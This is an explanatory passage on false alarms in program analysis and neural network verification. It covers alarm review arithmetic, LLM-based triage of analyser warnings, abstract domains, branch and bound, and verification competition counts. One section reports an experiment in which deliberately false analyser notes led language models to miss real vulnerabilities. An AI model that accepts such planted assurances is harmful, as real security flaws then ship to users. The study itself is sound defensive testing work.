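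The word "sound" is also used in the opposite sense. Smaragdakis notes that a dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, is usually called sound if it warns only of true bugs. Facebook's race detector, RacerD, moved towards that kind of guarantee. Its developers had planned to prove programs free of data races, but the Android team needed a tool within months. So the developers gave up that goal and instead showed that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the analyser reports only real races. Programmers fixed over 2,500 races in the year to March 2018.

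### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a sound analyser raises 5,000 alarms, about half as many as AstréeA raised on one of Airbus's display programs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that reviewers spent about 10 minutes on each alarm, and a second person spent another 10 on those the first had judged false. At these rates, 5,000 alarms would take 833 hours to review once, and up to 1,667 hours with second reviews. One person working 1,600 hours a year would need between half a year and slightly more than a year.

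Now let r be the number of real faults among the alarms, and m the fraction of them that a tired reviewer wrongly dismisses. The expected number of missed faults is m·r. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − m)^r.

If there are 50 real faults and the reviewer dismisses each with probability m = 10%, the reviewer misses five on average and has a 99.5% chance of missing at least one. To have a 95% chance of missing none, the reviewer could dismiss only about one real fault in 1,000.

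A second reviewer who checks every dismissed alarm reduces the expected number of misses to m²·r, or 0.5, but the chance of at least one miss is still about 40%. Even these figures are optimistic. They assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but Coverity's experience suggests that the same confusing reports mislead many people.

The analyser in this example is sound because it raised an alarm for every fault, but the process as a whole is unsound. Once the reviewer has dismissed a real fault, the company declares a faulty program safe, which soundness is supposed to prevent.

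A company that wants fewer bugs and doesn't need a proof can compare two losses. With the sound tool it loses the fraction m of the faults. Suppose an unsound tool overlooks a fraction u of them, and its shorter list makes reviewers lose only a fraction m′ of the rest. The total loss is

u + (1 − u)·m′.

If u is 20% and m′ is 5%, the company misses 24% of the faults with the unsound tool. That tool is the better choice if reviewers would skip or dismiss more than 24% of the real faults on the sound tool's longer list. This is plausible, since Linux developers left 39% of an unsound tool's reports without a verdict. The sound tool still has one advantage, because a wrongly dismissed alarm stays on a list where someone may find it later, whereas the unsound tool has no record of the faults it overlooked.

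### Do false alarms make people miss real ones?

The comparison depends on whether m rises with the number of false alarms. Researchers have tested this in computer security, where analysts review alarms about possible intrusions. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) randomly assigned volunteers at an American university to two groups and analysed results from 51 of them. Each person judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. For one group 25 of the alarms were false, and for the other 43 were. No participant knew the rate in advance or learned whether their answers were right.

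| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real alarms recognised, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms recognised, median | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. It recognised fewer real alarms on average, but its median was higher. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), so the experiment gives no clear evidence that false alarms made people miss real ones.

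The change in the mix of alarms would produce most of the fall from 80% to 33% even if people judged each alarm in the same way. The first group's mean scores imply that it escalated about 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones. At these rates, 74% of the escalated alarms would be real in a set of 25 real and 25 false alarms, but only 31% would be real in a set of 7 real and 43 false ones, because the second set has many more false alarms to escalate by mistake.

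The sessions lasted about an hour, so they could not show how reviewing alarms for months affects someone. Layman and Roden also mention an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people did miss more malicious emails, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. An analyser that raises thousands of alarms for a handful of faults is closer to that case.

Studies in hospitals cover longer periods but have weaker designs. According to research cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and intensive care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off, and American regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares nurses' responses before and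 after a manual for managing alarms was introduced. The share of alarms that nurses checked and dealt with rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so they still silenced, ignored or were slow to answer more than half. Some of those alarms surely needed no response, but the percentages don't show how many.

AI assistance can help reviewers recognize false alarms. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a system that pointed out which features of a security alert deserved attention. People who received this help once per alert judged 86.5% of alerts correctly and took 142 seconds on each, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds for unaided people. The assisted group correctly identified 53.8% of the false positives, while the unaided group identified none. A version that gave help in several steps did not improve accuracy over unaided review.

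### Language models as reviewers

Several teams now use language models to review alarms. At Tencent, Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms from the company's own analyser. Human reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. In the most accurate method the team tested, static analysis extracts the conditions along the path to the suspected bug, and a language model checks whether they can all hold at once. If they cannot, the program can never reach the bug and the alarm is false.

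| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% (about 26 of 105) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% (about 22) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% (about 15) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% (about 13) |

Here m, as defined above, lies between 12% and 25%. When Claude Opus 4 was asked only to reason step by step, it dismissed fewer real bugs (6%), but it also removed only 25% of the false alarms. Accuracy alone does not show this tradeoff. LineVul, an older classifier, scored 76% by dismissing every alarm, including all 105 real bugs.

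The model reviewed each alarm in at most two minutes, for at most 12 cents. Du and colleagues conclude that the method can replace at least one round of human review without compromising reliability. That is true only if a person still checks every alarm the model dismisses, as Tencent's second reviewers do for alarms that people dismiss. Otherwise the company would miss at least one in eight real bugs. The data cannot show whether people would do better, because the study treats human verdicts as the correct answers.

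Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested how well AI agents filter out false alarms from static analysers. The agents can open further files and investigate an alarm over several steps. One test used 2,740 small Java programs, some with deliberate vulnerabilities. One of the safe programs stores a user's input under one key of a table and a fixed text under another, then runs a command with the fixed text. Two of the four analysers warned that the user could control the command, because they did not track which key held which value. At least one of the four flagged over 92% of the safe programs, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%. On newer C and C++ code, an agent identified 95.5% of the false alarms, while the same model without tools identified 36.4%. Xiong and Zhang warn that the more aggressive filters also suppressed real vulnerabilities.

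Improving the analyser can lose true reports, just as filtering its output can. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports changes to the search rules of CodeQL, a popular bug finder, that removed 409 of 500 false reports but also 1 of 8 true ones. With only eight true reports, the real rate of loss could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

The models in the Tencent study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. System designers also try to make the mistakes less harmful. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps every alarm in a batch if the call to the model fails or returns a malformed answer. *VulnSAGE* (2026) lets the model answer "uncertain" and counts both the real defects the model keeps and the false alarms it rejects. Neither precaution catches a real defect that the model confidently dismisses.

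Models can also be too trusting of an analyser, unlike the programmers Coverity met. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, along with notes from an analyser, some of them deliberately false. When a note claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models tended to believe it, and their detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note claimed that an existing check was missing, they usually looked for the check and found it, and accuracy never fell significantly. Having one model verify each note separately recovered 12 points under false assurances, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. A soundy analyser can give the same kind of false assurance wherever it ignores part of a program's behaviour, so a model that reviews its output may repeat the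 analyser's errors as well as make its own.

Even if engineers triaged every warning correctly, they would still have to fix the bugs. According to Sadowski and colleagues, Google's engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of those they reviewed, but fixed only 16%.

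## How does a neural network verifier lose precision?

A network verifier loses precision when it replaces the exact behaviour of neurons with simpler shapes. The family of shapes it uses, its abstract domain, determines how much it loses and how long it runs. One small network is enough to compare the main domains:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x between −1 and 1.

If x is positive, the first term equals x and the second is 0. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and subtracting the second gives x again. Either way, the last term cancels the rest, so y is always 0. Suppose an engineer asks a verifier to prove that y is at most 1, or at most 0.25. Both statements are true, so a failure to prove either is a false alarm.

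The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input z can have either sign. Most domains exactly handle the other neurons, which are called stable. Below, l and u are the lowest and highest values of z. Both neurons in the example are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1.

### Intervals

With intervals, an unstable ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from 0 to u. For the weighted sums between activation layers, the verifier takes the midpoints c and half-widths r of the incoming ranges and computes Wc + b ± |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the constants. For a layer with n neurons and n inputs, this takes about 2n² multiplications, only twice as many as evaluating the layer once.

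In the example, both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier computes an upper limit on y of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. It therefore raises a false alarm on "y is at most 1". Intervals lose relations even without a ReLU, so interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −2 and 2.

Intervals are still useful, because they may give precise bounds on a different network for the same function. For example, the constant 0 is also a network for y, and every method bounds it exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that, for any chosen tolerance, every continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network that approximates it and whose interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance.

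In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) studied classifiers for points on a line. They proved that for a certain data set of three points, no ReLU network of any shape lets intervals prove robustness at every radius up to where regions with different labels meet. With one hidden layer, intervals can fail well below that limit. If neighboring points are 2 apart and their labels alternate, no network with one hidden layer allows an interval proof of robustness within a radius α of at most 1 once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. They also showed that one-hidden-layer networks can be fully robust on such data, so the proofs fail because of the interval method, not the networks.

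### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope keeps track of where uncertainty came from. It writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Weighted sums are then exact, because the multiples of each noise term simply add up or cancel. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term for the gap between them. In the example the slope is 1/2, so

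ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4,

where e₁ and e₂ are the new noise terms. When the verifier computes y, all the multiples of x cancel and (e₁ − e₂)/4 remains, which is at most 0.5. The verifier can now prove that y is at most 1 but not that it is at most 0.25. Each noise term costs about n² multiplications per layer, and their number grows with every unstable neuron.

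Linear bounds do not require the two lines to be parallel. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), still joins the end points of the function, but the lower line can be λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses this rule, as does the mathematically identical DeepPoly.

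They work backwards from the output. Where a neuron has a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes its upper line, and where the coefficient is negative, its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left. In the example, ReLU(x) has a positive coefficient and ReLU(−x) a negative one, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + λx − x = 1/2 + (λ − 1/2)x.

The largest value this can take is 1/2 + |λ − 1/2|. Implementations usually set λ to 0 or 1, depending on l and u, and either choice gives an upper bound of 1, which is worse than the zonotope's 0.5. Setting λ = 1/2 would match the zonotope. On real networks, the freedom to choose λ usually helps. CROWN certified perturbations up to 26% larger than a method restricted to parallel lines, and handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Newer versions adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, which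 would find λ = 1/2 here.

The extra precision requires more computation. To find the limits of all n neurons in a layer, the verifier must multiply two n × n matrices for each earlier layer, and each product takes about n³ multiplications. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is about a billion multiplications for each earlier layer, compared with two million for the whole interval step.

### The barrier for separate neurons

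A verifier can also use both lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. The three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The triangle's error is greatest at z = 0, where it allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l) although the true output is 0. This greatest error is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and it doubles to 1 for a range from −2 to 2. Loose limits in one layer therefore make the triangles in the next layer larger, so errors build up with depth.

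To make full use of the triangles, the verifier solves two linear programs for each neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper. In the example, the upper limit on y is still 0.5. At x = 0, the first triangle allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while the second allows ReLU(−x) to be 0, and no constraint captures how the two values depend on each other. Every method that relaxes each neuron separately therefore raises a false alarm when checking "y is at most 0.25".

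*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this limit. Intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and several methods based on dual optimisation problems all replace each activation function with convex bounds over its input range. For ReLU networks, none of them can be more precise than the triangle with the tightest input ranges that linear programs can find. The proof does not cover semidefinite programming, splitting into cases, or shapes that span several neurons.

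Salman and colleagues computed the optimum for a range of image classifiers to see how many false alarms better engineering of the fast methods could remove. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the optimum was only modestly better than the fast methods. On one digit classifier, a fast method left 71% of test images without a certificate, the optimum left 62%, and an exact solver with an hour per image left 34%. The result depended on training, and for networks optimised for this kind of relaxation, the optimum came within three percentage points of the exact answer.

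*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still treating one neuron at a time, by relaxing each neuron over its separate inputs instead of over their weighted sum. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two numbers p and q between 0 and 1 as q + ReLU(p − q). The triangle gives ReLU(p − q) ≤ (p − q + 1)/2, which allows the maximum to be as high as 1.5. Relaxing over p and q separately adds the bound ReLU(p − q) ≤ 1 − q, which holds because p and q are at most 1, and adding q gives the exact limit of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through this case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. With the triangle alone, rewriting the network would not help, because Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers gets exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs.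 Relaxing over separate inputs makes no difference to y, however, because each of its neurons has only one input.

### Several neurons at once

The bound on y becomes exact when the verifier bounds both neurons together. As x runs from −1 to 1, the triple (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) moves in a straight line from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0), then in a straight line to (1, 1, 0). The smallest convex shape containing this path is the triangle with those three corners. At each corner the second number minus the third equals the first, so the same is true everywhere on the triangle, and y is 0.

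Finding the smallest such shape for a whole layer takes time exponential in the number of neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons. It encloses each group's possible inputs in an octahedron, which limits sums and differences of variables much as Astrée's octagons do for pairs. This takes 3^k − 1 inequalities for k neurons, or 26 for three and 242 for five. PRIMA then cuts the octahedron wherever an input is zero. Every ReLU is linear within each piece, so the outputs are easy to describe. A fast approximate method encloses all the pieces in one convex shape, and a linear program combines the shapes from all groups.

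PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on networks with curved activation functions. But it can use only a fraction of the possible groups of neurons, because even a layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three.

Analyzing larger groups of neurons together would not remove every false alarm. Mao and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, whose first layer outputs the pair (u₁, u₂). The pair can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never their midpoint, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the network can reach and 0 at (1, 1). If a verifier encloses each layer's outputs in a convex shape, that shape must include (1, 1) because it contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2). The verifier therefore cannot rule out a final output of 0, however many of the layer's neurons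 it analyzes together.

From this idea Mao and colleagues derived what they call the universal convex barrier. It applies to any relaxation that works layer by layer or spans a fixed fraction of the layers, but not all of them. For every convex input region with flat faces and every error, however large, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation is wrong by at least that much. A similar result holds for sigmoid and tanh, and the proofs have computer-checked versions in the Lean proof assistant. The theorem doesn't establish that trained networks are usually among those that cause such errors, but it does mean that no convex relaxation of this kind can be a complete verifier by itself.

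| Domain | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Work for a layer of n neurons | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Output between 0 and u | About 2n² multiplications | 2 |
| Zonotopes | Two parallel lines | About n² per noise term | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 or 1 | One line above, one below | About n³ per earlier layer | 1 |
| Linear bounds, best λ | The same, with an adjusted slope | The same, several times over | 0.5 |
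| Triangle | Three lines | 2n linear programs | 0.5 |
| Groups of neurons | One convex shape per group | One shape per group, then linear programs | 0 |

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also remove errors by splitting a problem into cases, as the first section did with the absolute-value network. Branch and bound does this repeatedly, but only where a fast relaxation has failed. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which each failed proof attempt shows where the over-approximation needs to be tighter. Here is how it proves that y is at most 0.25:

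1. Compute an upper bound with a relaxation. The triangles give 0.5.
2. Compare the bound with the property. If it were at most 0.25, this case would be finished. It is not, so the verifier continues.
3. Find the input at which the relaxation reaches its worst value, here x = 0, and run the real network on it. A violation would be a true counterexample and end the search. The real output is 0, so the counterexample is spurious.
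4. Choose an unstable neuron and make two cases, one for each sign of its input. Return to step 1 with each case.

If the verifier splits on the sign of x, both neurons are stable in each case, so the relaxation is exact and the upper bound is 0.

In larger networks, the verifier has thousands of neurons to choose from in step 4. A common rule picks a neuron with a wide input range, but Li and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Neuron A has inputs between −2 and 18, and neuron B between −4 and 4. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. A's upper line gives 9 instead of the true 8, an error of 1, while B's gives 2 instead of 0. Splitting the narrower neuron B therefore removes twice as much of the error that blocked the proof. Their method finds a suitable point with almost no extra computation, because the verifier already has a linear bound on the output, and the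 signs of its coefficients determine the worst corner of the input box.

The order in which the verifier checks the cases also matters, but mainly when the property is false. Zhang and colleagues built Oliva, a tool that first checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems it ran up to 80 times faster than other verifiers, and the gains were clearest where a counterexample existed. When the property holds, the verifier has to check every case whatever the order, so a better order does little to clear false alarms.

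Splitting is now standard. The three best tools in the 2025 neural network verification competition all combine a relaxation with a search over cases (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with adjustable slopes, and PyRAT, in third place, uses several kinds of zonotope.

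### Why splitting stalls

Now let a network add up n copies of y, each with its own input. The sum is still always 0. Intervals give an upper bound of 2n, and the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately gives 0.5n. Splitting on the sign of one input makes one copy exact and lowers the relaxation's bound by 0.5 in both resulting cases, but leaves the other copies' bounds unchanged. To prove that the sum is at most 0.25, the verifier must fix the signs of all n inputs in every case, which takes 2^n cases.

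With 20 copies, the bound starts at 10. After k rounds of splitting there are 2^k cases, and the bound is 10 − 0.5k. The verifier needs 1,024 cases to bring it down to 5 and 1,048,576 to bring it down to 0. Each further improvement of 0.5 doubles the number of cases, so a search can make quick progress at first and then run out of time. A property that holds by a wider margin is therefore far easier to prove. Proving that the sum is at most 5 takes about a thousandth as many cases as proving that it is at most 0.25.

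A better rule for choosing which neurons to split can't help here, because all the copies are alike. Clause learning, used by the competition's runner-up, NeuralSAT, can't help either. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out, but each combination in this example involves all n signs, so each record excludes just one case. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN cut the running time on one class of problems by more than half. But if the number of cases doubles with each split, halving the work allows only one more split in the same time.

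Joint relaxation avoids this exponential growth in cases. It treats each copy's two neurons as a group, finds that the copy is exactly 0, and adds up the results. PRIMA also splits into cases inside a group, but it merges them before continuing, so the groups' computation times add instead of multiplying. Mao and colleagues found the same difference for a network that computes the maximum of d numbers. Splitting with a common single-neuron relaxation takes 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 numbers, while the best layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting.

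The number of cases grows more slowly in a real network than the 2^n of n independent copies, because fixing the sign of one neuron often narrows the ranges of others and makes some of them stable. But the useful groups of neurons are harder to find than in an example built from obvious pairs, since a layer of 200 neurons has about 2.5 billion possible groups of five.

### Can a verifier copy Astrée's remedy?

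Astrée's developers would have removed the false alarm on y by adding a domain that records the lost relation, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Such a rule is easy to write. If two neurons in a layer have exactly opposite inputs, the first neuron's output minus the second's equals the first neuron's input. With this rule, a verifier would prove the sum of any number of copies without splitting.

New domains helped Airbus because its generated code repeated the same blocks. Training a neural network does not guarantee such repetition, since it adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error and nothing makes two neurons exact opposites. Approximate patterns could still be useful. If the two neurons' inputs add up to at most δ in absolute value, instead of exactly 0, the relation holds to within δ, which may be enough to tighten a bound. Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, do contain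 repetition, because they apply the same weights at every position in the image. A relation between two such sets of weights would hold at all positions, though the ranges l and u would differ from one position to the next. It is an open question whether trained networks contain enough of these relations to justify searching for them. PRIMA does not depend on them, since it forms its groups by a general rule.

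Researchers have more often adapted the network to the verifier, by training the network so that a particular relaxation is nearly exact. The networks on which Salman and colleagues found almost no gap were trained this way. However, Baader and colleagues note that training with intervals, the usual relaxation, severely reduces accuracy. Airbus could not have adapted its flight control software in this way, because the software's behaviour was already fixed.

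### Language models that write the rules

The same small set of operations, such as activation functions, recurs in every network. For each one, a verifier needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns bounds on the inputs into bounds on the output. A sound transformer must be correct for every possible input range, and experts have usually derived these rules by hand. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write them instead.

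The model receives a description of the operation and the domain, the grammar of a small specialised language, and two worked examples. It proposes several candidate rules, and a checker and a second model repair any that are malformed. An automatic solver then tries to prove each rule sound for all input ranges. If none passes, a cost function measures how far true outputs fall outside the proposed bounds at sample points, and the best candidate goes back to the first model with counterexamples.

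One test was HardSigmoid, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3 and is flat on either side. For inputs from −4 to 4, one early candidate used the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the upper and the lower bound. At x = 3 this line gives 0.875, which is below the true output of 1, so the solver rejected it. The four models tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, needed different amounts of help, and GPT-5 found a sound rule without any counterexamples. Gu and colleagues knew of no earlier DeepPoly rule for this function that was sound for all ranges.

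The solver could not handle three curved functions, GELU, ELU and sigmoid, so the researchers checked those rules by hand. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises, but the published description of its rule wrongly assumes that it always rises, and so takes the lower and upper limits from the two ends of the input range. For inputs from −3 to 1, this gives a lower limit of about −0.004, although the function's outputs go as low as −0.17. If the code follows the description, the rule is unsound and could certify an unsafe network. The straight-line bounds in the same rule are correct.

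The generated rules were as precise as handwritten ones where those existed, but results for new functions varied. On small perturbations of handwritten digits, verifiers with the GELU rule certified 94% and 100% of the correctly classified images on two networks, but with the ELU rule they certified only 14% on another network. The ELU rule uses −1 as the lower line for every range of negative inputs. This is very loose for inputs between −0.2 and −0.1, where the true output never falls below −0.19. The search does not tighten the line because its objective function is zero for any sound rule, however imprecise, and the program stops at the first one it finds.

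## How often does a neural network verifier fail to prove a true property?

On one network, the verifier with the ELU rule raised alarms on 86% of the correctly classified images, but this result doesn't show how many were false. Some of those images may have a misclassified neighbour within ε that nobody has found, and the alarms on the rest are false.

A case is unresolved when the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, and only one or the other can show whether the property is true. Researchers therefore rarely know the exact false alarm rate, but they can bound it.

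### Limits from proofs and attacks

An input's robustness can be established by a proof or refuted by a successful attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the allowed region and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most favours a wrong label. Whenever a step leaves the region, the attack moves the input back inside. Any misclassified input it reaches is a counterexample. If it reaches none, a counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the region.

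Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly. A verifier proves 620 of them robust, an attack breaks 250, and 130 remain unresolved. So between 620 and 750 of the inputs are robust. The verifier raised 380 alarms, of which at most 130, or 34%, are false. It left at most 130 of 750 robust inputs, or 17%, unproved.

In general, with P inputs proved, B broken and U unresolved,

false share of alarms ≤ U / (B + U), and

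missed share of robust inputs ≤ U / (P + U).

The false share matters most to someone reviewing the alarms, while the missed share matters more to a company that wants to show how robust its network is. Papers often report certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when attacked. The gap between the two is the unresolved share, here 13% of the correctly classified inputs.

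Trying a stronger attack or a second verifier on the 130 unresolved inputs can narrow the limits. If the attack breaks 40 of them, at most 90 of the 380 alarms (24%) are false. If the second verifier proves 50 of them, at least 50 of the first verifier's alarms (13%) are false.

### Counts from the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP is a good source of such counts. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an "unknown", a timeout or a crash earned nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a wrong proof can be counted as correct if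 no tool finds a counterexample.

The smallest network had 275 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had 138 million. A benchmark went into the regular track if at least half the teams voted for it, and into an extended track otherwise. The 16 regular benchmarks contained 2,699 instances.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It left 124 unresolved, or 4.6%. Therefore, at most 10% of its alarms were false, and it failed to prove at most 8% of the true properties. The following table gives the results for each benchmark, with upper limits in the last two columns.

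| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved | False share of alarms | Missed share of true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 | 40% | 15% |
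| CORA, digits and photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 | 17% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 | 71% | 42% |
| ViT, photographs (extended track) | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 100% | 38% |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in the other ten regular benchmarks. How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool solved all 18 instances for the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, but some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The two ViT networks are much smaller, but they are transformers, which have more kinds of curved operations than a ReLU network, and their properties let every pixel change.

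NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, solved 1,101 instances in 2025, with 747 proofs and 354 counterexamples, and left 59% unresolved. Its 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 may be unreliable, because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees and the organisers marked 19 of them as wrong under a second scoring rule. On the other 15 benchmarks, NNV proved 557 properties and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,393. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, NNV failed to prove at least 836 true properties, so at least 43% of its 1,942 alarms on those benchmarks were false.

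The July 2026 competition had a larger regular track, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It failed to solve the other 209, including one for which the organisers penalised its answer. At most 15% of its alarms were false, and it missed at most about 10% of the true properties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in only two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. NNV improved to 1,991.

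The winner's unsolved share rose from 4.6% to 6.2% when the regular track gained difficult benchmarks, including ViT. The tool had not become weaker. On CIFAR-100, it left 40 of 200 instances unsolved, compared with 71 the year before.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026, and all three found the same 139 properties true and the other 47 false. Their results make it possible to count the false alarms from the other tools. One of those, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It proved 54 properties, found counterexamples to 38 and left 94 unresolved, of which 85 were true. If every unproved property counts as an alarm, 64% of SuperSimple's 132 alarms were false, and it failed to prove 61% of the true properties. The three tools that solved every instance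 proved all 85 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The three best tools therefore reached zero false alarms on ACAS Xu, as Astrée did on Airbus's control software. But the ACAS Xu networks are small, with only five inputs, and a quarter of the properties are false.

A designer can also build a benchmark whose correct answers are known in advance. The designer of SAT ReLU generated 50 satisfiable logical formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, then encoded each as a network, so half of the 100 properties are true. In 2025, PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties, so 41 of its 91 alarms (45%) were false. α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 100.

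Whether an unresolved case is likely to be safe depends on how the network and the property were created. All of PyRAT's unresolved cases on SAT ReLU were safe, as were 90% of SuperSimple's on ACAS Xu, so the true rates for those two results are at or near the upper limits. In contrast, every property in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench is false by design, so any case a verifier leaves unresolved there is a real fault. The counterexamples were deliberately hidden from standard attacks. NeuralSAT found 30 of the 50, and the tool CORA found none.

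### Why these shares are not deployment rates

Benchmark proposers choose instances that will separate good tools from bad ones. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For ViT, they also removed images that an attack with 1,000 restarts could break. As a result, the winner found no counterexamples on ViT, and all its alarms there might be false. On an ordinary sample of images, the same tool would have produced more proofs and more counterexamples.

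The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how large this effect can be. It uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, tested on 10,000 images per network with 1,000 seconds per image, timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. The competition used 60 tasks selected to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 deliberately taken from the timeouts. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 unresolved, or 37%. The selection and a shorter time limit made the unresolved share seven times as large for the same networks.

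Time limits are short because all the instances of a benchmark normally have to fit into six hours. The limits were 20 seconds for safeNLP, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. An engineer preparing a safety-critical network could let the verifier run for days. It is uncertain how much this would help, since the number of cases can double with each split.

Verifiers can also perform better in competitions than they would for a typical user, because developers know most of the benchmarks in advance and adjust their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that a practitioner usually runs a verifier with its default settings and may lack the expertise to tune dozens of options.

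### Networks not trained to be verified

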